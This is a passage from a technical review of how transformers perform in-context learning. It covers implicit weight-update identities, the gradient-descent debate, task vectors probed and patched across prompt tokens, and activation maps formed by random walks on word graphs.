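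Transformers can also learn curved functions this way if earlier layers convert the inputs into suitable features. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained models on outputs of the form

y = w·Φ(x) + noise

where Φ was the same nonlinear function in every prompt and w was new each time. Probes suggested that the lower layers computed Φ(x) and the upper layers fitted w. To test the upper layers separately, the researchers fed them ordinary linear regression problems through a newly trained input layer, and they solved these almost optimally. The part of the model that learns from the prompt is thus itself a trained part, and can work on data from a different source.

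### An identity that holds for any prompt

The match with gradient descent requires particular weights and works best without a softmax. Dherin and colleagues avoid both restrictions by asking a weaker question. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP without the context, and a + d the vector it passes with the context. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. They look for a change D in that matrix that has the same effect as the context:

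(W + D)a = W(a + d)

This is true whenever Da = Wd. One solution is

D = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since aᵀa = ‖a‖². The matrix has rank one (or zero, if Wd = 0), and it exists whenever a is not zero. If W is the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), then D is

[0 0]
[1 0]

and (W + D)a = (1, 1), which equals a + d.

The difficulty is that D depends on the query token through both a and d. Suppose the same context also adds (0, 1) to a second query whose vector is (0, 1). The MLP should now behave as if it had received (0, 2), but with the first D it still behaves as if it had received (0, 1). The formula gives the second query a different matrix:

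[0 0]
[0 1]

A given query also has more than one solution D. For example, the sum of the two matrices above would work for both queries. Dherin and colleagues choose the D with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is a sensible convention, but nothing in the model requires it.

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries a + d past the MLP, so matching the output requires adding d to a bias as well as changing W. The bias adds a vector to the stream, just as an experimenter does with a function vector, so this part of the "weight change" is equally a change of activations.

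Dherin and colleagues checked the identity in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. The identity holds by algebra, even for an untrained network given meaningless input, so this agreement only confirms their arithmetic. They also write the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. As they acknowledge, any sequence of additions can be written this way, because adding G to the weights W is always a gradient step on the linear loss −trace(GᵀW).

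Their comparison with fine-tuning is more informative. They gave a trained regression model a growing list of examples and calculated D for a query. Separately, they trained the model's MLP weights on the same examples by gradient descent. Both methods reduced test error similarly, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. The implicit update therefore resembles learning, at least in a model trained for regression.

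In another experiment they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads tokens one after another. The same identity applies to it. With attention, each new example changed D less than the one before, but with the recurrent layer the changes to D never settled. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the size of each change in D is the size of the change in Wd divided by the length of a, so one could make the same comparison from the activations alone.

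Dherin and colleagues also tried to find a single update for all queries. For one context, they calculated the exact updates for up to 100 queries, fitted one matrix to them by least squares, and tested it on 100 other queries. As they used more queries for the fit, the error on new queries approached the error on the fitted ones. Testing on new queries is essential because a matrix with n columns can fit any n linearly independent queries perfectly. The model had one layer and was trained on linear regression, so the result does not show that a single matrix would work as well for a language model.

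### The objection from language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish two claims. The first is that some weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its examples. The second is that training on ordinary text gives a language model such weights. Constructions support the first claim. The trained regression models give only limited support to the second, because they were trained entirely on prompts in the format used to test them, while language models see such lists only occasionally.

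Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the second claim. One is that, in a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak because the construction only needs certain products of matrices to have the right values, and many pairs of dense matrices have a sparse product.

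Their question about the factor η/N is harder to answer. The construction stores this factor in the output matrix, but N is the number of examples, which varies between prompts. In the worked example, the factor is 0.2 because the learning rate is 0.4 and there are two pairs. With one pair it should be 0.4, but the matrix cannot change. A softmax might partly solve this, since its attention weights sum to one and therefore average over the examples.

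The order of the examples provides another argument against equating in-context learning with batch gradient descent. Batch gradient descent sums over the examples, so their order has no effect, but language models often change their answers when someone rearranges the prompt. Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, and found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to order. Any procedure that exactly matches in-context learning must be equally sensitive to order, and batch gradient descent is not. The theoretical argument does not exclude gradient descent that processes the examples one at a time, because its result can also depend on order.

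Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning and gradient descent directly on natural tasks, fine-tuning either the whole model or plausible parts of it. Agreement between the results varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples, and the two methods changed the output probabilities in different ways. The model might still perform gradient descent on some inner model that nobody has identified, but a hypothesis that allows any inner model, features and loss is very hard to test. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

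The mathematical identity from Dherin and colleagues applies to language models, but it does not resolve this objection. Shen and colleagues count a learning procedure as equivalent to in-context learning only if it produces one set of updated weights that gives the right outputs for every query. The identity produces new weights for each query, and Dherin and colleagues accept that a single fixed update probably cannot represent a context exactly in an ordinary transformer.

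An approximate weight update may still be possible. The best evidence so far that examples in a language model's prompt act like a reusable weight change comes from Xiong and colleagues, who averaged task operators over several queries and reused them on others. But these experiments do not show that the effect grows with each example as gradient descent would predict.

### Regression in a few dimensions

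*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) keeps the comparison with regression but does not claim that the model uses gradient descent. It starts from the idea that related tasks differ in only a few respects. If inputs have d coordinates but the tasks depend on only r directions, a learner that knows these directions has to estimate r numbers instead of d. The paper calls the r directions the concept subspace.

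Their theory concerns ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They show that its prediction is exactly the sum of a regression within the concept subspace and a leakage term from the other directions. Suppose x has two coordinates and y is always twice the first. After the single example x = (1, 1), y = 2, ridge regression with a tiny penalty gives both coordinates a weight of about 1. For the query (3, 0) it predicts 3, whereas a regression on the first coordinate alone would predict 6, so the leakage is −3. With a second example, x = (1, −1) and y = 2, the weights become (2, 0), because the second coordinate changed and y didn't.

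If a transformer works in a similar way, a small part of its activations should carry most of what it has inferred about the task. Tang and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, and twelve examples per prompt. They ran each query after correct examples and after corrupted ones, for instance with shuffled answers. At layer 30, they looked for the directions in the query token's activation that varied most with the target outputs, and kept 73 of 4,096. They then patched different parts of the activation from the correct prompt into the corrupted one:

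| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

With correct examples, accuracy was 66.0%. A second test patched in only the concept subspace of the activation from a prompt about the same entity but a different relation. The model then gave the answer for the other relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace from unrelated tasks. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, as did a translation task.

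These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary small patch would have worked, but the subspace may carry part of the answer as well as the task. Both prompts in a patch concern the same entity, and layer 30 is near the end of the model, where the activation may already encode "Cairo" as well as "give the capital". Choosing directions by their relation to the outputs makes the subspace more likely to include the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting their vectors with a dummy query. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have found the full circuit.

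They also compared the positions of prompts within the subspace after 1, 2, 4 and 10 examples, using 50 different sets of examples for each of eight relations. The positions became more similar with more examples, mostly between one and four. We would expect this if each example improved an estimate of the task, but simply averaging the examples' contributions, as *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes for function vectors, would have much the same effect. So the experiments support a compact task state in language models, but they don't show that the model computes it by regression, let alone by gradient descent.

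### The same answer without the weight

Even an exact equivalence does not settle what the model computes along the way. In the worked example, one can get the answer for the query 3 by forming the weight first:

0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3 = 2.0 × 3 = 6.0

or by comparing the query with each example:

0.2 × (2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.0

The second calculation adds up the stored outputs, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query, without ever computing the weight 2.0. Attention normally works in this order. Von Oswald and colleagues also mention this interpretation, called kernel smoothing, but consider it too limited for deeper models, where successive layers can keep improving the fit.

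The two calculations give the same output for every query, so testing the outputs cannot distinguish them. They differ in what the model has to store. A model that formed the weight could then discard the examples, and some architectures do store such a matrix. A standard transformer instead keeps the examples' keys and values in its cache and compares each new query with them.

For the one-layer regression model, "temporary weight change" therefore accurately describes what the prompt does to the function from query to answer. The mechanism is a trained attention head reading a state left by the prompt, so the case fits all three readings of "temporary subnetwork". Calling it a weight change is still useful because it leads to predictions that the rank-one identity does not make. Repeating a pair should double its contribution, and the effect of deleting a pair should be calculable in advance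 for every query.

A comparable test in a language model would estimate an update from some queries, add examples one at a time, and check whether a fixed learning rule predicts the answers to other queries. If it did, researchers would still need to determine which features and loss the rule uses, since they cannot choose these in a pretrained model as they can in a small regression model.

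## When a task representation appears and fades within a prompt

A model could infer the task once, from the first few examples, and keep a representation of it until the prompt ends, or it could build a new one each time it has to answer. Hendel and colleagues took the original task vectors only from the last arrow, so those vectors don't distinguish these possibilities. Li and colleagues repeated the transfer at other tokens and trained probes there. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether a task representation lasts from one token to the next.

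### Two tests at the same tokens

Each example in their prompts has a line such as "Q: Germany" followed by a line such as "A: Berlin", so every example contains the same five format tokens: "Q", a colon, a line break, "A" and a second colon. Because the token "Q" is the same in both tasks, any difference in its activation between the capitals and antonyms tasks must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

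Li and colleagues ran their experiments on 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals, translation into French, picking a word from a list and counting the colours in a list. They mainly used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but also ran the experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

The probes had to identify which of the 14 tasks a prompt contained, so guessing would give about 7% accuracy. For the transfer test, Li and colleagues took the activation at each format token in prompts with up to 32 examples and patched it into the same format token of a zero-shot prompt. They searched for the best layer separately for each token, so a token could not fail the test merely because its task information was in a different layer from the others'.

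### Readable almost everywhere, transferable before an answer

Once the prompt contained one complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at nearly every format token. In the transfer test, activations from the second colon often restored the task, but those from the other four tokens left accuracy close to zero on most tasks, no matter how many examples came before.

A few tasks were exceptions, such as picking the first of five words. Li and colleagues suspect that patching the other tokens worked there because the answer sometimes starts with the same token as the input. A patch that only made the model repeat the start of the input would then count as a success.

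To check that the probes were not just detecting differences in vocabulary, Li and colleagues also trained probes on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. Question and answer word counts still differ between some of these tasks, but a probe that relied only on word counts would be right about 56% of the time, since it could not distinguish, for example, picking the first word of five from picking the last.

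Li and colleagues call the readable information "inert" and the transferable kind "active" and "just-in-time". *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) also uses "inert" for information that a probe can decode but that plays no causal role in the response. The transfer test shows that the activation at "Q" is not enough to set the task by itself. The model may still use it together with other activations, so the test cannot show that the information there is inert by that definition.

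"Appearing" and "fading" refer to whether the model computes a transferable vector at each new position in the prompt. The terms can also wrongly suggest that something switches off after a colon, but the colon's keys and values stay in the cache. At the next answer colon, the model computes a new vector and can use information from the earlier colons through attention.

### More examples help, except with counting

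The vector at the second colon and few-shot accuracy both improved as the prompt gained examples, and the ratio between the two stayed fairly stable. So the model gathers evidence from several examples at a single token, even though most of the tokens in between don't yield a usable vector.

This held for 12 of the 14 tasks in Gemma 3. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the answer to "snake, gold, indigo" in the colour task is "two". With 32 examples in the prompt, the models counted much better, but the transferred vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy at every model size.

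Counting may require intermediate results that a single vector doesn't hold. The patch might also erase something useful, since it overwrites whatever the model has already computed at the colon about the list. Function vectors avoid this problem because they are added to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but Li and colleagues report that these tasks were still difficult to transfer with function vectors. The difficulty is probably not just recognising colours, because the vectors did transfer a task that asks for the position of the colour in a list.

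In Qwen3, two tasks that don't involve counting, translating into French and picking the first of five words, also fell below half of few-shot accuracy at all three model sizes. The need to keep a running state may therefore not be the only reason one vector fails to carry a task.

As examples accumulated in Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts for the same task generally became more similar and shorter, as one might expect if each example removed some uncertainty. But in some Qwen3 models, their variance and length increased. More examples can therefore improve the vectors without making them converge.

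Function vectors gave the same overall picture in Qwen3, where they appeared mainly at the second colon. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, perhaps because the values in its residual stream grow so large that the added vector has little effect. The two methods have therefore been shown to agree only in the replication models.

### How much of an answer one vector covers

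The tasks so far required only one short answer. Li and colleagues used tasks with several answers in a row to test whether a transferred vector keeps working. One task asks for three antonyms, so that "fall, everybody, intact" becomes "rise, nobody, broken". Others reverse a list or move its first word to the end. Six mixed tasks apply a different operation to each word.

They patched the vector once, at the colon before the answer, and let the model continue. They measured the decline only on questions that the model had answered completely correctly with eight examples, so if a later answer failed, it wasn't simply because the model could never have produced it.

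The model kept answering correctly in several of the tasks that repeat one operation or work on a whole list. In others, its accuracy fell from one answer to the next. It fell most in the mixed tasks, where the vector usually supported only the first operation.

Take a mixed prompt with eight examples, in which the model has to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The next question is "upper, Greece, artists", and the correct answer is "lower, Athens, artistes". The patching results suggest the following sequence:

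| Token | Correct next output | What an activation from this token can restore |
|---|---|---|
| "Q", first colon, line break, "A" | | Usually very little |
| Second colon | "lower" | The antonym task, but rarely the later tasks |
| First comma in the answer | "Athens" | The capital task, in some cases |
| Second comma in the answer | "artistes" | The translation task, in some cases |

The evidence for the last two rows comes from patching commas. Li and colleagues took the activation at a comma in the answer to an eight-example prompt and wrote it over the matching comma while the model answered without examples. For comparison, they also tried putting the colon's activation at the comma. Averaged over the mixed tasks, the results were:

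| Model | Next answer correct, colon's activation | Next answer correct, matching comma's activation | Remaining answers correct, matching comma's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

The activation at a comma seems to cover only the answer that follows it. The near-zero scores for the colon's activation are harder to interpret. If that activation encodes "give the antonym", it should make the model produce an antonym at the comma too, which the test would count as an error. The colon's activation could still contain weaker information about the later tasks.

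In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector for antonyms alone was close to the vector for antonyms as the first part of a mixed task, but the two formed separate clusters. This is a hint that the vector may also reflect the later tasks, though the different words in the prompt could explain the difference. Vectors taken at the commas also performed worse than vectors for single tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation of a later task is spread over the colon and the comma.

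These experiments measure how long a task lasts after an experimenter has transplanted it. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the model can attend to the examples again at every comma. The patched prompt has no examples, so information about the task can come only from the patch. The rapid decline shows that one colon's activation cannot replace the examples throughout a mixed answer, but it does not show that the later tasks fade while the examples are still in the prompt.

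The patched model's success on repeated tasks may not depend entirely on the vector. Once the model has written "rise" as the answer to "fall", that answer is itself an example of the antonym task, and the second answer may depend partly on it. In a mixed task, the first answer would be a misleading example, which could contribute to the difference in results between repeated and mixed tasks. Replacing the first answer with an unrelated word before the model continues would help separate the effect of the example from that of the vector.

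### When a patch transfers nothing

A failed patch at "Q" might mean that the model has no usable task representation there, or that "Q" in a zero-shot prompt is the wrong place to insert one. Li and colleagues tested this by moving activations between different tokens.

Activations from the first colon, which comes before the question, partly restored some tasks when patched into the second colon. The first colon must therefore have held some usable information, even though patching activations into it had little effect. In Qwen3, a vector from the second colon could also restore tasks to some extent when inserted at other format tokens. Both effects varied with the task and the model.

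The readable and transferable information also overlap. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish their 30 tasks using activations from the four other format tokens in Gemma 3 27B, then tested it on the second colon. It identified every task correctly except many of the list tasks, where its accuracy was about 75% (chance was about 3%). Leaving the first colon out of the training data raised this to 81%, so the result does not depend on that token's partial ability to transfer.

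They then looked at the 20 directions in which the transferable vectors varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of the direction the classifier used lay within the space they span, compared with 10–25% for the other list tasks. When the classifier received only those 20 directions, its accuracy fell to 35% on the list tasks but stayed at about 99% on the rest. This suggests that a task leaves a fairly consistent trace throughout the prompt, and that the second colon adds something the model needs to act on the task. As with any probe, though, the overlap does not show which parts later layers use.

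Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a more extreme failure of single-token patching in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*. They patched activations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct between prompts for eight tasks, each with five examples. Their probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the final example, but replacing the activation there at any of the 28 layers never made the model do the other prompt's task.

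Replacing the activations at the outputs of all five examples worked much better for some tasks. With a source prompt for capitalising words and a target prompt for repeating them, the model switched to capitalising in 94% of cases. Replacing every token of the examples gave 96%, while replacing only the inputs gave 0%. The effect was strongest at layer 8 and had almost disappeared by layer 16, perhaps because information from the examples had already passed to later tokens.

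Cheng and Zhang conclude that the task is distributed over the examples' outputs. This conclusion is plausible, but their test differs from Li and colleagues' test in two important ways. The target prompt still contained examples of the original task, so a patch at one of them competed with the other four. They also tried single patches only at the last token of the final example and the first token of the query. They did not try the token just before the answer, where Li and colleagues had most of their success and Hendel and colleagues could override conflicting examples with one vector.

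Their 94% is also unusually high. Across all 56 pairs of tasks, replacing the example outputs transferred the task in only 16.7% of cases on average, and 40 pairs were below 10%. Adding a full stop to the capitalised word in one of the two prompts reduced transfer to zero. Cheng and Zhang interpret this as evidence that the activations encode the form of the output rather than an abstract operation. That fits the format-dependent function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues found, but it means that a failed multi-token patch doesn't prove that the task is missing either.

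Another of their tests added noise to the first token of the query. In the first half of the model, this reduced accuracy by 53–100%, and they describe the position as necessary for the task. But that token is part of the word the model has to process, so damaging it could ruin the answer even if it held no information about the task.

### Patching several components at once

A representation can also be spread over layers at the same token. Wessel tested this with a task in which the model is given two words and has to repeat the first or the second, depending on the rule in the examples. Without examples, accuracy was 1% on the first rule and 8% on the second. When Wessel patched in the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads from prompts with ten examples, accuracy rose to 56% and 73%.

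The same two words produced opposite answers depending on the source prompt. On the first rule, patching only the nine heads from the circuit's final stage gave 18%, so the full patch did more than insert an answer those heads had already retrieved. Patching random heads gave less than 1%. A transferable state can therefore consist of contributions from many heads. However, this experiment took all of those contributions from the query, so it did not test whether other tokens also carry the task.

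There is a similar sign for instructions. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) finds that patching two layers of OLMo-2 1B together improves the target answer more than patching either one alone, an effect it calls "superadditivity". A search that tests one layer at a time, as Li and colleagues' did, could miss part of such an effect.

However, using more tokens does not help on every kind of task. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, vectors at every arrow did slightly better than a single vector on the two-way tasks. But with three examples in the prompt, the extra vectors changed accuracy on factual tasks from 84.0% to 85.4% and on translation from 79.5% to 78.1%, and both differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs. The last arrow may already have contained most of what these vectors could contribute.

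For longer answers, the most relevant alternative is Xiong and colleagues' task operator, which also captures the examples' effect on the answer tokens. Their experiments indicate that capturing this effect is important, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that one patch before the answer is often not enough. Because the operator renews the intervention at every token, these results don't mean that an ordinary task state survives by itself.

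*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) also reports success over long answers, using attention patches trained on 32 samples. On grade-school maths problems, Llama averaged 70.3% with these patches, the same as with many examples in the prompt. The patches also worked for writing summaries and for building sentences from given words. These results show that an intervention can remain effective over many tokens. They are weaker evidence about what the model does on its own, because training can find a patch that differs from any state that examples would produce.

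### What keeps a concept active

Some contents do stay active over longer stretches of text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They then ranked the words by how strongly an activation pointed in each word's direction. The top-ranked word tended to stay the same across nearby tokens in the middle layers, but changed much more from one token to the next in the early and final layers.

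They also gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were among the 25 highest-ranked in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked this high at a time. This number stayed the same as the list grew, with recent words replacing older ones.

Lists from a single category gave a different result. After the model had read the first few animals, nearly all 80 animal words in the list ranked highly, including those it had not read yet. They seem to have ranked highly because the model represented their category rather than remembering each word separately.

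To find out what ends this activity, Gurnee and colleagues combined four 20-word blocks, each from a different category. A category's words stayed active throughout its block but disappeared within a few words of the next block's start. The change of category, rather than the number of tokens that had passed, ended their activity.

This does not contradict the just-in-time vectors, because ranking words is closer to probing for a task than to transferring one. The category may also last because each new animal in the list prompts the model to represent animals again. A task representation could last in the same way, because each example and answer gives the model new evidence of what to do next.

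## Random walks on a graph: a map appears in the activations

A model learns during training that cows and horses are animals, so a list of animals can activate a category it already has. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a prompt can also give words a structure that training could not have supplied. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then generated each prompt by a random walk, which starts at one word and keeps moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, adding each word it reaches to the text. The model receives only the resulting sequence, such as "apple bird milk sand sun", with no mention of the grid, and has to predict a word that could come next.

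This is the graph-tracing task. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Here the nodes are words, and the edges connect neighbours on the grid.

Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, with walks of up to 1,400 tokens. They averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). The plot showed no grid when there was little context, but as the context grew, the words moved until neighbours on the grid were also neighbours in the plot, most clearly in the later layers. Words on a ring or a hexagonal grid produced similar maps, as did four other models from the Llama and Gemma families. The words' positions were random, so this structure must have come from the prompt.

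### Measuring the map

Two-dimensional plots of activations can mislead, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be zero if all 16 words had the same activation, which would be useless as a map. One way to avoid this is to divide the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words. Park and colleagues also standardised the activations, which prevents them from all being the same, and got similar but noisier results.

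They proved that if activations have the lowest possible energy and do not collapse in this way, their principal components give a predictable drawing of the graph. The measured components were close to this prediction for the grid and the ring (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95), but less so for the hexagonal grid (about 0.75).

As the prompt grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy (the total probability the model gives to valid next words) began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure first and that this allows it to predict well. The timing fits their conclusion, but it would also fit a single mechanism that produces the map as a side effect and takes longer to improve the predictions.

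### Words that already have an order

Earlier research had found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from the ring. At first the model predicted days according to their usual order. It soon stopped, and with more examples it began to follow the new order.

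The activations changed less than the predictions. The days of the week still formed a circle in their usual order in the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where its Dirichlet energy fell. The prompt had therefore added a second arrangement without erasing the trained one, and the model could follow the new order even though that order accounted for less of the variation in the activations.

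### Copying is enough for the task

The model may not need a map to predict the next word. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so an induction circuit that copies "bird" when "apple" appears again always gives a valid answer. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama does the task this way.

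Park and colleagues had already compared the model with a copying baseline. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that the current word has occurred among the previous l tokens is

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 16 words and 50 tokens, this is 0.96. The measured accuracy curves fit neither this formula nor a version that requires two earlier occurrences. They rose slowly at first and then quickly, and the turning point came later for larger graphs. In Arditi's replication on the 4 × 4 grid, Llama needed about 1,000 tokens to reach an accuracy of 0.90. Both versions of the formula assume flawless copying once a word has occurred often enough. A real induction circuit could be as slow as Llama was if the correct matches received too little attention at first, so the mismatch rules out perfect copying but not induction heads.

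Arditi tested the heads directly. He ranked all 1,024 heads in the model by how they attended on repeated random sequences, then set the outputs of the strongest ones to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on long walks | Map |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Still a grid |
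| 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

A word on this grid has three neighbours on average, so random guessing among the 16 words would have an accuracy of about 0.19. Accuracy was lower without the induction heads but kept rising as the prompt grew, whereas it stopped improving without the 32 previous-token heads.

The map alone is not enough to sustain the model's accuracy, which fell by more than half when the induction heads were removed, even though the map survived. The results leave open whether the map contributes at all, because removing the previous-token heads both destroyed the map and deprived the induction heads of their input, and either loss could explain the drop. Arditi claims in the abstract that induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance. The ablations leave some of it unexplained,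 since the remaining accuracy of 0.40 is about twice the chance level, though weaker induction heads that he did not remove may account for the rest.

### A map made by mixing neighbours

Arditi also proposes an explanation for the map. In a random walk, the preceding word that a previous-token head records is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's activation therefore contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours:

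ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ eⱼ

The sum runs over the neighbours of word i, and |N(i)| is how many it has.

Take four words on a ring, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and represent them by four orthogonal vectors of length 1. The squared distance between any two is 2, so nothing about the vectors reflects the ring. Now add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

ẽ₁ = e₁ + ½(e₂ + e₄)

ẽ₂ = e₂ + ½(e₁ + e₃)

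ẽ₃ = e₃ + ½(e₂ + e₄)

The difference between neighbours 1 and 2 is ½(e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄), and its squared length is 4 × ¼ = 1. The difference between the opposite words 1 and 3 is e₁ − e₃, and its squared length is 2. One round of mixing has therefore moved neighbours closer together, but not opposite words. The four words now sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, in the same order as on the ring. The Dirichlet energy, divided by the total squared distance over all pairs, falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

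Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a single round of mixing made the 4 × 4 grid visible. Llama's activations also showed signs of mixing. For example, when "math" followed "plane", the activation for "math" tended to lie between the average activations for the two words.

The calculation leaves out much of a real transformer, where a head passes on only part of the previous word's vector and later layers transform the result again. Still, it shows that a grid-shaped plot is weak evidence that the model has worked out the grid's layout, because averaging over pairs of adjacent words can produce the same plot.

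### Why the map appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so neighbour mixing should produce a map early. Arditi acknowledges he cannot explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

Sample size doesn't explain the delay. For each average, Park and colleagues pooled the last 50 tokens from each of 16 prompts, with one prompt starting from each word. This gives about 50 occurrences per word whether the prompts are 100 or 1,400 tokens long.

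*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory that may explain part of it. In its simplified transformer, each attention layer averages a word's vector with those of related words, such as its neighbours, and repeating this over many layers smooths the map. Within each layer, the activations for different occurrences of a word also converge on a single vector as the context grows. At position k, the distance from that vector is at most γ/√k, where γ is a constant, so the limit is about 3.7 times smaller at position 1,400 than at position 100.

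The theory thus predicts a sharper map in longer prompts, but the limit shrinks gradually, which doesn't explain a sudden change. Yang, Tanaka and Hu also assume that the heads already attend to the right words, roughly in proportion to how often those words occur. They estimate that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. If real heads need hundreds of tokens to settle into these patterns, the theory leaves out the cause of the delay. Measuring the relevant heads' attention at different points in the walk would help to test this.

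### Does the model use the map?

To test whether the model uses the map, Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the activation of the last word in the prompt to match the average for another word. If the model uses these components, it should then predict neighbours of that other word. On the grid, its top prediction was one of these neighbours 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. On the ring, the figures were 61% and 20%. Changing three components raised the success rates to 68% on the grid and 77% on the ring.

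The components therefore affect the predictions, but they also help identify the word. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" may simply make later layers treat the current word as "sand" and copy what followed "sand" earlier. This would work even if the coordinates only distinguished the words and the distances between them meant nothing. Park and colleagues describe their intervention as rudimentary and the causal evidence as incomplete.

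Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted the map instead. Its location in the activations depended on the arrangement of the words. When the same words had new positions, the map appeared in almost unrelated directions, as neighbour mixing would predict. Ransome therefore kept the arrangement fixed, combined the maps from ten walks into three directions, and removed these from the activations in Llama-3.1-8B:

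| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| Three map directions | 69.5% |
| 32 "copy heads" | 28% |
| 32 "copy heads" and three map directions | 20% |

The copy heads appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads. Removing both the heads and the map directions did more damage than removing the heads alone, so Ransome concludes that the map is only part of how these heads help the model.

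Removing random directions is a weak comparison, however, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little information of any kind, while the map directions are among those that best distinguish the 16 words. Removing the map directions could make it harder to recognise a word, which would also impair copying. A fairer comparison would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not bring neighbours together. In Arditi's experiment, removing 32 previous-token heads disrupted the map, yet in the last row of the table, deleting the map directions still lowered performance by another 8 percentage points. Either part of the map had survived, or the directions contained something else that the model needed.

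### A map that the model cannot use elsewhere

A model that has learned the layout of the grid should be able to answer other questions about it. Lepori and colleagues tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

The first test changed only where the walk appeared. In one format, the walk began the model's reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to start its reply with the next word. The models usually gave a valid word in the first format but struggled in the second, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

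The map was about equally good in both formats. Lepori and colleagues measured its Dirichlet energy and its distance correlation, which compares the distances between activations with the number of steps between words on the graph. The small differences favoured the format in which the models did worse. Longer walks of 1,500 tokens did not solve the problem.

One would expect this if the models were copying. When the walk is in the model's own reply, the current word is the last token, and an induction head can match it to its earlier occurrences. When the walk is in the user's message, the last token is part of the formatting, so the model first has to retrieve the final word of the walk. Lepori and colleagues did not remove any heads, so they did not test this explanation.

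In their second test, adaptive world modelling, the prompt continued after the walk with pairs of words that followed a new, unstated rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". The model then had to apply the rule to a word that had not appeared among the examples. Most prompts contained ten example pairs, but those for the two-step rule on the 4 × 4 grid contained six, because only eight such pairs exist.

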